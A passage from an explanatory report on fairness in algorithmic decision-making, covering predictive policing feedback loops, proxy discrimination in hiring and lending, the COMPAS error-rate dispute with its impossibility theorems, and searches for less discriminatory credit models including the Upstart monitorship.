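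The hire rates for the two models are estimates, because many of the applicants they picked were never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated the rates by reweighting the outcomes of similar applicants who were interviewed. They then checked whether recruiters had been acting on information missing from the data. The company assigned résumés to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. If the strict screeners had been spotting weaknesses that the data didn't show, the applicants they passed should have done better in interviews, but they did no better.

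This is strong evidence that the recruiters were leaving good candidates out, but it does not come from a live trial. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five, the model could learn only from those five. The bonuses also shrink over time, so the gain in diversity lasts only if the new candidates turn out to be good. "Good" here still means that this company's managers wanted to hire them. Only a small number of hires had performance ratings, and these weakly favoured the models.

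### When predictions produce their own data

Police software can distort its own training data more directly than hiring software does. Suppose two districts, East and West, have equal amounts of crime, and residents of each usually report 30 offences a month. In January, East has one extra report by chance. The software forecasts more crime there, so the department sends its spare patrol. In February the patrol comes across 20 offences, such as drug possession and public drinking, that nobody would have reported. West has just as many unreported offences, but no officer is there to record them, so the February records show 50 offences in East and 30 in West. The department feeds these figures into the software, which again forecasts more crime in East, and the department sends the patrol back there in March.

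The loop is weaker for crimes such as burglary, which police mostly learn about from victims. A developer can therefore limit it by training only on reports from the public, provided the records include the source of each report. Records in Plainfield, New Jersey, did not include this information. Using only public reports also introduces a different bias, because some groups report crimes more readily than others.

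Crime clusters in particular places, which gives defenders of forecasting by place a reasonable starting point. One study in Seattle found that 4.5% of blocks accounted for half of reported incidents over 14 years. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) describes predictive policing, at its most disciplined, as an extension of "hot spots" policing, which has some of the strongest evidence in criminology. But the software is worth buying only if it gives officers information they don't already have.

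The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) checked this for Geolitica, a company called PredPol until 2021. The news organisation's journalists compared 23,760 predictions made for Plainfield between February and December 2018 with the city's crime reports. Each prediction named a type of crime, a police shift and a box about 500 feet across. They made the boxes slightly larger to be generous, and left out the 129 predictions where an officer had turned up, since a patrol might have deterred the crime.

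Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 matched a reported crime, a success rate of 0.6%. For burglary the rate was about 0.1%. These rates were bound to be low because Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types. Software that issued 23,760 predictions and matched each crime once would still have been right only 1.4% of the time. A fairer test is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". A police chief in Elgin, Illinois, whose department had stopped using the software, wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

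Plainfield's police said they rarely if ever used the software to direct patrols, so the Plainfield case tests the software's accuracy in one city but not the feedback loop. It is unusually clean evidence about accuracy, because in most places the patrols would have altered the outcomes.

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product, but said it had not bought the code for Geolitica's prediction model. SoundThinking had already acquired HunchLab, another major forecasting tool, in 2018, according to the digital rights group EFF. SoundThinking (2025) said that the number of customers for ResourceRouter, its software for directing patrols, more than doubled in 2024, but it did not give the number.

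Amnesty International UK's *Almost three-quarters of police forces attempt to predict crime* (2025) counted at least 33 British police forces that had used systems to predict crime or profile people. The UK government wants a map of crime concentrations across England and Wales running by 2030. So forecasting by place continues under other names. A department buying such a system today should ask for the check that The Markup did, preferably on the department's own records from before any patrols follow the predictions.

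### Removing the trait but keeping its traces

A common safeguard is to delete race, gender and other protected traits from the inputs. This prevents the most blatant discrimination, but a model can often infer much of the removed information from other data, such as the neighbourhood and arrest records in the example above.

Amazon's hiring tool is the best-known case. A team at the company began building software in 2014 to give job applicants one to five stars (Dastin, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Reuters, 2018). The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018). By 2015 Amazon knew that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union explains in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool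 Discriminated Against Women* that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in a women's rugby team, and graduates of certain women's colleges.

A developer can delete a word once someone has noticed it, but subtler signals, such as a choice of sport or a gap in employment, are harder to list in advance. Li and colleagues mention an audit of a different résumé screener that found the two strongest positive signals were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at school. Amazon's tool also had a more basic fault, which removing every trace of gender would not have fixed. Its results were almost random, according to Arab News's version of the Reuters report (2018), and the company shut the project down.

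A recent lending case involved inputs that the lender chose deliberately. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations. Earnest denies them and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court has tested them.

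Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate, a US government figure for how often former students of a given college default on their loans. The model therefore judged applicants partly on whether their former classmates had defaulted. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. The rate may help predict default, but the settlement gives no figures for its predictive value or the size of the racial gap. Earnest's models also used the rank of an applicant's school. Until June 2023, a "knockout rule" automatically rejected anyone who was not a citizen and had no green card, before any assessment of whether they could repay.

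The state's complaint about testing is more useful to other lenders. It alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or checked the effect of individual inputs such as the default rate. Company policy required written confirmation that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any. The state also said that staff had used their judgement to pick the original model's inputs and weights, and that Earnest then built a model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier decisions. If so, the second model's target was past approval, and any arbitrariness in the first model carried over.

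Under the settlement, Earnest can't use the Cohort Default Rate or school rank in any model, and it has to test its models every year and whenever it changes one. It must also keep each application's inputs and score, and the repayment history of each loan it makes. These records would have made the alleged problem with the default rate easy to find years earlier, but they won't show what happened to the applicants Earnest turned down.

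### When the file is too thin

Even if a lender picks a sensible target, removes the suspect inputs and tests the result, its scores may still be less accurate for some groups because it has less information about them. Using credit records for 50 million Americans, Blattner and Nelson found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default 7% to 9% less well, measured by AUC, for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others.

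Blattner and Nelson found that about half of the gap came from what was in the credit files. Some people had few loans, a short history or only one type of credit, and others had past defaults. Blattner and Nelson also tested whether the model contributed to the gap, because developers fit it mostly to the majority and the law restricts its use of race. They trained a separate model for each group and also tried giving the disadvantaged groups more weight. Neither change made much difference, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs.

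Noise of this kind hurts good borrowers in particular. Suppose an applicant's file indicates a 4% risk of default, the average for her group is 10%, and the lender approves anyone below 7%. If a sensible lender should put 80% of the weight on her file and the rest on the group average, it estimates her risk at 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2% and approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. With that much more noise, the lender should put only about 45% of the weight on her file. Its estimate rises to 7.3% and it turns her down, although her record is the same. Without a loan to repay, her file stays thin.

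In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have approved by their own commercial standards. The simulation holds the rest of the market fixed, so the real effect could be smaller.

A fairness constraint adjusts a model so that its results are more equal between groups. It can require a lender to approve more people with thin credit files, but the lender still won't know which of them would repay. Some of the new borrowers will default, and the lender will still refuse some applicants who would have repaid. To tell them apart, the lender has to collect new data, such as records of rent payments, or make some of these loans and see who repays.

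## Choosing a measure of equal treatment

Any system that flags people will flag some of them wrongly, so whoever builds or buys it has to decide what it would mean for those mistakes to fall equally on different groups. Several sensible measures exist, but they usually give conflicting results. Journalists and the developer of COMPAS, a tool that scores people's risk of reoffending, examined the same county's records and both calculated correctly, but they reached opposite conclusions about racial bias because they used different measures.

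### What each side measured

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica tested the scores. Its journalists obtained scores for 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They counted a medium or high score as a flag, matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

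ProPublica published the counts for defendants with two years of records:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |

With *N* for the total number of people in a group, three measures of equal treatment follow from these counts:

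- Equal flag rates, also called statistical or demographic parity: (TP + FP) / *N* is the same in each group.
- Equal false positive rates: FPR = FP / (FP + TN) is the same in each group.
- Equal predictive values: PPV = TP / (TP + FP) is the same in each group.

Two more quantities matter below. The base rate is *p* = (TP + FN) / *N*, and the share of true cases missed, or false negative rate, is FNR = FN / (TP + FN). For Broward County, the counts give:

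| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Share of true cases missed | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |

ProPublica's case rested on the second and third rows. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among those who were arrested again, the tool missed a far larger share of white defendants. The gap in false positive rates remained when the journalists counted only high scores as flags, at 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Differences in criminal history don't explain the whole gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white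 defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

Northpointe replied by citing the fourth row. Flagged defendants in both groups had about a 60% chance of a new arrest, so a judge who read a flag that way would not be misled about either group. ProPublica's own counts support this. If anything, flagged Black defendants had new arrests slightly more often than flagged white defendants.

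*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a mistake in assembling the dataset that affects one side's figures more than the other's. The mistake left too large a share of people with new arrests in the data, and correcting it lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The two error rates barely move, because each is calculated only among people who had a new arrest or only among people who didn't, so the relative size of the two groups doesn't matter. Predictive value does change, because it is calculated across both groups. If the error rates stayed exactly the same, the overall predictive value would fall from 61% to about 52%, so nearly half of all flags would be wrong. ProPublica's finding survives the correction, but the flag looks less informative than either side thought.

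### Why the measures cannot all match

The measures are tied together by arithmetic. In a group of *N* people, *p* × *N* are true cases and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so

TP = (1 − FNR) × *p* × *N*.

The other (1 − *p*) × *N* people are not true cases, and the tool flags a share FPR of them, so

FP = FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N*.

By the definition of predictive value, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV. Substituting the first two lines into this one and rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova uses:

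FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

The Broward figures fit it:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The first factor, the odds of a new arrest, is 63% larger for Black defendants. The last factor, the share of true cases caught, is 38% larger. The middle factor is 15% smaller, which offsets part of the difference.

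If a tool has the same predictive value in two groups and misses the same share of true cases in each, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, a tool with equal predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. This result applies only to tools that make some correct flags and some wrong ones. A tool that never flagged anyone wrongly would have a false positive rate of zero in every group, whatever the base rates.

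Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

1. Scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people in a group given a score of 30%, 30% are true cases.
2. People who are not true cases have the same average score in both groups.
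3. People who are true cases have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available data show with certainty who is a true case.

The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who are not true cases and *y* the average score of people who are. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

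(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*, or equivalently *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

Conditions 2 and 3 require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates are 50% and 40%, *x* must equal both 1 − *y* and two-thirds of 1 − *y*. Both can hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimated risks by intuition would face the same limit. Broward County couldn't have satisfied everyone by replacing COMPAS with a better formula, or by using no formula, as long as the base rates differed and prediction was imperfect.

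### What the theorems leave open

These results rule out perfect equality on every measure at once. A tool that is far from equal can still often improve on several measures together, although people commonly take the results to mean that a gain on one must be a loss on another.

Suppose better records had let COMPAS flag 100 of the 461 white defendants it missed and clear 50 of the 805 Black defendants it wrongly flagged. The gap in false positive rates would shrink from 21.4 percentage points to 18.6, the gap in missed cases from 19.7 points to 9.4, and the gap in predictive values from 3.8 points to 1.0, and the tool would be more accurate. So a developer who cites the theorems to defend a large gap still has to show that that gap was unavoidable. The theorems also don't establish which measure to prefer. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan state that they are not recommending how to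 settle such conflicts.

In practice, few people insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values could often all match to within five percentage points when the groups' base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by 20.

They tested this on 32 combinations of a prediction task and a trait such as sex or race, drawn from five real datasets. For each one, an optimisation program searched for a selection of people that met all three conditions without lowering predictive value. It succeeded for at least some selection sizes in 29 of the 32. In data on bank customers in Taiwan, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, it succeeded at every size. It tended to do better when base rates were close to 50%. In New York commuting data, it succeeded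 at many sizes despite a gap of 21 points between racial groups, because around half of people were true cases. In data from a German exam in Ukraine, where the gap between rural and urban pupils was 18 points, it succeeded at no size, because only about one in nine pupils was a true case.

This is encouraging, but the program used each person's actual outcome, which a lender or a court can't know in advance. The experiment shows that suitable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model to find them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the groups' base rates must become nearly equal, or prediction nearly perfect, as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. The two findings are compatible because a gap of five points is well above zero.

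Approximate equality can also make a tool miss more true cases. In Broward County, base rates for Black and white defendants differed by 12 percentage points. If the figures for white defendants stayed the same, but COMPAS had a false positive rate of 28.4% for Black defendants and missed 52.6% of those who went on to have a new arrest, its predictive value for Black defendants would be 63.9%. All three measures would then be within five points of the white figures. But the share of missed cases among Black defendants would have risen from 28% to 52.6%, which many defendants would welcome but some of their neighbours would not.

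### When equal error rates mislead

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that equal false positive rates are the wrong goal. They prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone, set by weighing the harm of detention against the harm of the crimes it prevents. Two people with the same risk then get the same treatment. But false positive rates will usually differ between groups, because they depend both on how the court treats people close to the threshold and on how many people in each group are far above or below it.

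Their example uses new arrests for violence in Broward County, where the base rates were 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. They estimated each defendant's risk and assumed a threshold of 25%, which means jailing four people to prevent one violent crime. The estimates were about equally good for both groups, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The gap therefore didn't come from worse information about Black defendants.

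The least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates would be to set the threshold at about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text swaps these two figures, which contradicts its own discussion.) A court would then jail white defendants with a 20% risk and release Black defendants with a 30% risk. Since people mostly commit violent crimes against someone they know, Black communities would bear much of the extra crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that the rule could leave both groups worse off.

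A false positive rate can also fall without anyone being treated better. Suppose 1,000 Black defendants would not commit a violent crime and a court wrongly jails 300 of them, a rate of 30%. The police then arrest another 500 low-risk Black people for minor drug offences, and the court releases them all. The rate drops to 20%, although the same 300 people are in jail and 500 more have been arrested. A developer can produce a similar effect by throwing away information. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together, the false positive rates became equal only once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

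Calibration, which the developer relied on in its defence, is no safer on its own. A lender could score every applicant by the average default rate in their postcode and ignore their income and payment history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, these scores are calibrated by race. The lender can still use them to refuse nearly everyone in a mostly Black area, including people with excellent records.

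COMPAS also failed the type of test its developer used when comparing men and women. Fewer than half of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A woman with a seven was about as risky as a man with a five. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Wisconsin does use gender-specific tools, and its Supreme Court accepted this in 2016, reasoning that it makes the scores more accurate.

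The case for a single threshold is strong when the risk estimates are sound, but sound estimates are hard to get. The base rates here are calculated from arrests, so uneven policing may explain part of the gap between 51% and 39%. Every measure in the Broward table has the same problem, including the predictive values that Northpointe relied on. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that poor data can distort the estimates, and that different thresholds may be justified if detention harms one group more than another.

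Error rates also show how much punishment falls on people who do not reoffend, which a single threshold does not measure. Chouldechova shows that if a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average difference between the groups, among people who would not reoffend, is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants in Broward County with no new arrest would have spent an average of 6.4 more days in jail than their white counterparts. They would bear this extra burden even if the tool treated equally risky people alike. So ProPublica's figures are good evidence about who is harmed by the tool's mistakes, but weak evidence that the tool applied a harsher standard to Black defendants.

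### Investigating a gap before closing it

If every measure can mislead, a designer might use them to find problems without forcing any of them to be equal across groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take this position in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. In Narayanan's summary, unequal error rates are meaningful, but all such measures are "at best diagnostics" that may reveal discrimination somewhere in the wider decision-making system, and designers should not treat them as constraints to satisfy.

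For a court with Broward's figures, that would mean asking what caused the 21-point gap. If heavier policing did, the remedy is to predict a different outcome, such as arrests for violence. If the threshold is so low that it flags many people with moderate scores, the court can raise it for everyone. If the tool lacks information that would separate low-risk from high-risk defendants, the developer can look for it. Adjusting the thresholds until the two rates match would hide all three causes.

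The weakness of this approach is that nobody has to act on a diagnosis. A vendor can report a gap, promise to look into it and carry on selling. Regulators like fixed limits for that reason, and US employment regulators have long used one, the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates. A reasonable compromise is to agree in advance on a gap that triggers an investigation, with a named person who must either fix the cause or justify it in writing, but who doesn't have to change the scores.

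### Making and recording the choice

A builder or buyer still has to decide which measure to watch most closely, as Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model. The choice should start from what happens to people after a flag, since the same score can do different kinds of harm in different uses:

| What a flag leads to | Who bears a wrong flag | Who bears a missed case | Measure to put first |
|---|---|---|---|
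| Detention before trial | A defendant jailed for nothing | A possible victim | False positive rate |
| A place on a support programme | The programme, which wastes a place | A defendant who goes without help | Share of true cases missed |
| Refusal of a loan | A reliable borrower | The lender, and a borrower who ends up in default | False positive rate |
| Rejection for a job | A capable candidate | The employer | Flag rate, then false positive rate |

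US federal probation officers use a risk score that is meant to direct help to the people most likely to reoffend. A high false positive rate matters much less for that purpose than it does in a bail hearing.

The flag rate comes first in hiring partly because Chouldechova and others see equal selection as a natural goal there, and the law may require employers to consider it. It is also more practical, because employers can calculate flag rates across all applicants but can't calculate false positive rates without knowing how rejected candidates would have performed. Lenders have the same problem unless they approve some loans at random. Equal flag rates have a serious drawback when base rates really differ. Calibrated scores will then have different averages in the two groups, so matching the flag rates usually means applying different thresholds.

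Choosing a measure requires stating who bears each error and how badly it hurts them. A false positive can mean a month in jail or a declined credit card. A court that accepts the results of Stevenson and Mayson's survey would put far more weight on wrong flags than one that treats a short detention as an inconvenience. Some justice agencies have instead treated a missed case as 2.6 to 15 or more times as bad as a wrong flag. These weights largely determine the threshold, so whoever sets them should state them openly.

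Before it sees the results, the deployer should write down which measure it has chosen, why, and how large a gap it will tolerate. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure makes the system look best, as either side could have done with the COMPAS figures. Bell and colleagues also recommend setting the tolerable gap in advance, in consultation with the people affected and experts in the field.

Finally, it should also publish the other measures. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies which found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour. The review used predictive parity, the measure that Northpointe favoured, and they note that comparing error rates might have changed its conclusion. Reporting every measure takes little extra work once a court has counted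 its four kinds of outcome. For COMPAS, the report would have needed five rows for each group and a note that the outcome was a new arrest.

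## Reducing disparities in credit models

After choosing a target, data and a measure of equal treatment, a lender may still find that its model approves far fewer applicants from one group than from another. It can defend the model or look for one with a smaller gap. US lenders have more practice at this than employers or courts. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. Lenders have these teams mainly because regulators can examine their models without waiting for a complaint. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". A US regulator has since dropped disparate impact from its credit rules, so the pressure on lenders may weaken.

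A credit model that serves a legitimate business need can still be illegal if it has a disparate impact and another model would serve that need with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call the second model a less discriminatory alternative. Looking for one makes sense because accurate models often differ in whom they approve.

### Equally accurate models that approve different people

Default is hard to predict, so every credit model makes mistakes, and two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. One might rely on the length of an applicant's credit history and another on her bank balance. They will agree about most applicants but disagree about some near the approval threshold. If recent immigrants tend to have short credit histories but healthy balances, the model that relies on balances will approve more of them. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for cases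 where several models are equally accurate but make different predictions. Even a single training method can produce many models, because it usually involves some randomness, such as in which records it samples.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained standard models thousands of times on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The largest and smallest gaps in selection rates often differed by about 20%, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%. Most of the benefit came early, and after about 60 models each extra one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Lenders should see less variation, because they may have millions of records and these models were trained on samples of 3,000.

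Here is what the choice might look like for a lender with 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants. The figures are invented, and each good loan earns $1,000 while each default costs $5,000:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for predicting default | 0.760 | 0.757 |
| White applicants approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,720 (59%) |
| Black applicants approved | 900 (45%) | 1,020 (51%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.86 |
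| Defaults | 285 | 299 |
| Profit | $3,990,000 | $3,946,000 |

The adverse impact ratio is the approval rate for Black applicants divided by the rate for white applicants. Model B approves 120 more Black applicants and 80 fewer white applicants than Model A, and reduces profit by $44,000, or 1.1%. A lender that keeps Model A has to explain why its business needs the extra 0.003 of AUC. Switching to Model B requires the lender to be confident that the smaller gap will last, and to accept that some of the additional white applicants it rejects would have repaid.

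No US court or agency has said how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce disparities. Some lenders in Black and colleagues' interviews accept a loss of 1% or 2%, and others accept none. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another vendor asked why lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but won't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. A lender that treats the two losses differently will struggle to justify it.

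### Four ways to change the model

US credit law generally forbids using race, or a close proxy for it, as an input to a model. Lenders disagree about whether they may use race during training if the finished model doesn't use it. Many avoid doing so because they think it risks disparate treatment, but Black and colleagues believe these lenders read the law too strictly. Outside mortgages, lenders seldom know an applicant's race, so they estimate it from surname and address to test their models. The racial gaps they measure are therefore also estimates.

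The most common method, which lenders call "drop-one" analysis, is to remove one input, retrain the model, and measure the change in accuracy and the approval gap. Lenders can also replace an input, for example by treating every credit history longer than 20 years as 20 years, so that it reveals less about age. The legal risk is low because race plays no part in training. However, the model loses information, and the benefit can be small if other inputs act as proxies. One engineer called drop-one "an old school method" that no longer works. A more thorough version trains thousands of models with different inputs and settings, then picks the one with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough.

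Reweighting leaves the inputs alone and changes how much each past borrower counts in training. One version gives each borrower the weight

(group's share × outcome's share) / share with both.

Suppose a lender weights its data on 1,000 past borrowers so that white and Black borrowers have the same default rate. Of the 800 white borrowers, 80 defaulted, and of the 200 Black borrowers, 40 did, so the overall default rate is 12%. Each Black borrower who defaulted gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.12 / 0.04 = 0.6, and each Black borrower who repaid gets 0.2 × 0.88 / 0.16 = 1.1. With the matching weights for white borrowers, both groups have a default rate of 12%, so inputs that track race are less useful to the model. But if the real default rates stay at 10% for white borrowers and 20% for Black borrowers, the model will tend to underestimate the risk for Black applicants and overestimate it for white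 ones, and more of the loans will go bad. The finished model doesn't need an applicant's race, but the lender needs past borrowers' race to calculate the weights, which is enough to deter a cautious lender.

A lender can also add a penalty for the gap to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

prediction error + λ × approval gap.

λ sets how much accuracy the lender will trade for a smaller gap. Using 1 − AUC as the error, Model A scores 0.240 + 0.15λ and Model B scores 0.243 + 0.08λ. Model B has the better (lower) score once λ exceeds about 0.043. At λ = 0.1, the lender will give up 0.001 of AUC for each percentage point cut from the gap. Adversarial debiasing is a more elaborate method in which a separate model analyses the disparities and feeds back corrections during training. An engineer who had used a similar technique told Black and colleagues that it was "way more impactful"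 than drop-one. These methods use race, or an estimate of it, throughout training, so lenders with a strict reading of the law avoid them.

The last method leaves the model as it is and changes the threshold. The lender could accept Black applicants with up to a 15% risk of default and white applicants with up to 12%. It can reach almost any approval ratio this way, but it has to know each applicant's race when it decides. A white applicant refused at 13% could point to a Black applicant approved at 14%, which would be a very clear case of disparate treatment. Raising the threshold to 15% for everyone avoids that problem. If approvals rose to 70% of white and 57% of Black applicants, Model A's ratio would improve from 0.75 to 0.81, though defaults would also rise in both groups. US law also permits special purpose credit programmes, which can openly favour a disadvantaged group.

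Fear of breaking the rule against disparate treatment also leads lenders to restrict what their modellers can see, which can make discrimination harder to fix. At many lenders, the people who build models can't see data on race, and at some they can't see the results of the bias tests either. One engineer described modellers being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers an automatic bias check but limits how often they can run it, because running it 150 times might indirectly reveal demographic information.

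### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search for a fairer credit model concerns Upstart, a US company whose machine-learning model scores borrowers for banks and investors. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, warned that the model's use of education data could disadvantage communities of colour. The groups and Upstart agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test the model as an independent monitor.

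Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' entrance test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also separated out the colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group and began comparing them only with one another. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for this group, the model treats the college like any other whose graduates earn 10% more than average.

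The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for sex or age, and an earlier report had found none for race or national origin. The tests could not cover the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally. However, the adverse impact ratio for approvals of Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for seeking an alternative.

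The monitor retrained the core of the model with many combinations of inputs and settings, and discussed two of the results in detail:

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error, in points on Upstart's own measure | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Adverse impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
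| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would collect more fees under either alternative, while its lenders and investors would bear the direct losses. The profit estimates assume the existing model's predictions are correct, which biases the comparison in that model's favour.

To decide how much extra error was acceptable, the monitor measured how much the existing model's average error varied between tests. It estimated that the average error would fall within 10 points of the reported value about 68% of the time. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it adopted the model, so the monitor argued that an alternative within 10 points could serve the business equally well. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not. Model 2 also identified defaulters as well as the existing model did. Upstart's measure also covers early repayment, which costs investors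 interest.

Another experiment compared a simplified version of the existing model with an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period. On loans from the following quarter, the alternative was only 0.4 points worse. This evidence is suggestive but flawed, because the monitor had used data from that later quarter when choosing the alternative's inputs.

Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart use its method for future updates. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger, but rejected the 10-point approach to accuracy, arguing that the investors who supply its capital are highly sensitive to errors. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's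 Lending Model* (2024), records that neither side persuaded the other.

The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how to compare two models' performance. If Model A's AUC ranged from 0.750 to 0.770 across test samples, and Model B's was 0.003 lower on every sample, the monitor would say that Model B performs well within Model A's normal range. Upstart, which compares the models sample by sample, would say that Model B is reliably worse. Upstart's method is better at detecting a real difference, but a real difference can be too small to matter. The monitor's range is also flawed, because it shrank from 10 points to about five when the calculation used 15 test samples instead of five, although the cost of a bad loan had not changed. A limit on lost profit, agreed before anyone sees the results, would be easier to defend than either method.

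The monitor was right that a lender that tolerates no loss of accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative model, however elaborate its tests. Developers tune the original model to do as well as possible on one measure of accuracy, so almost any alternative will look slightly worse on it. Upstart says that its method, based on adversarial debiasing, can reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this. Upstart planned to use the method for approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost.

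### How far a search can go

Upstart's monitor searched by trial and error, which can find a better model but can't prove that none exists. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a program that can check this for simple models that add up weighted inputs. It searches for the smallest gap achievable on a given dataset while keeping both false positive and false negative rates within limits. Tests on consumer finance data showed that models may discriminate unnecessarily under common conditions. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that fairer alternatives exist in nearly all cases and that businesses should have to make reasonable efforts to find them.

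Mathematics is mostly on the side of those who want lenders to search. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measure a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ is now the relative cost of a bad loan. They prove that an equally useful rule with no approval gap exists, on a known population, unless the original model's usefulness exceeds

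*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁ / *n*₊, λ*n*₂ / *n*₋) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂).

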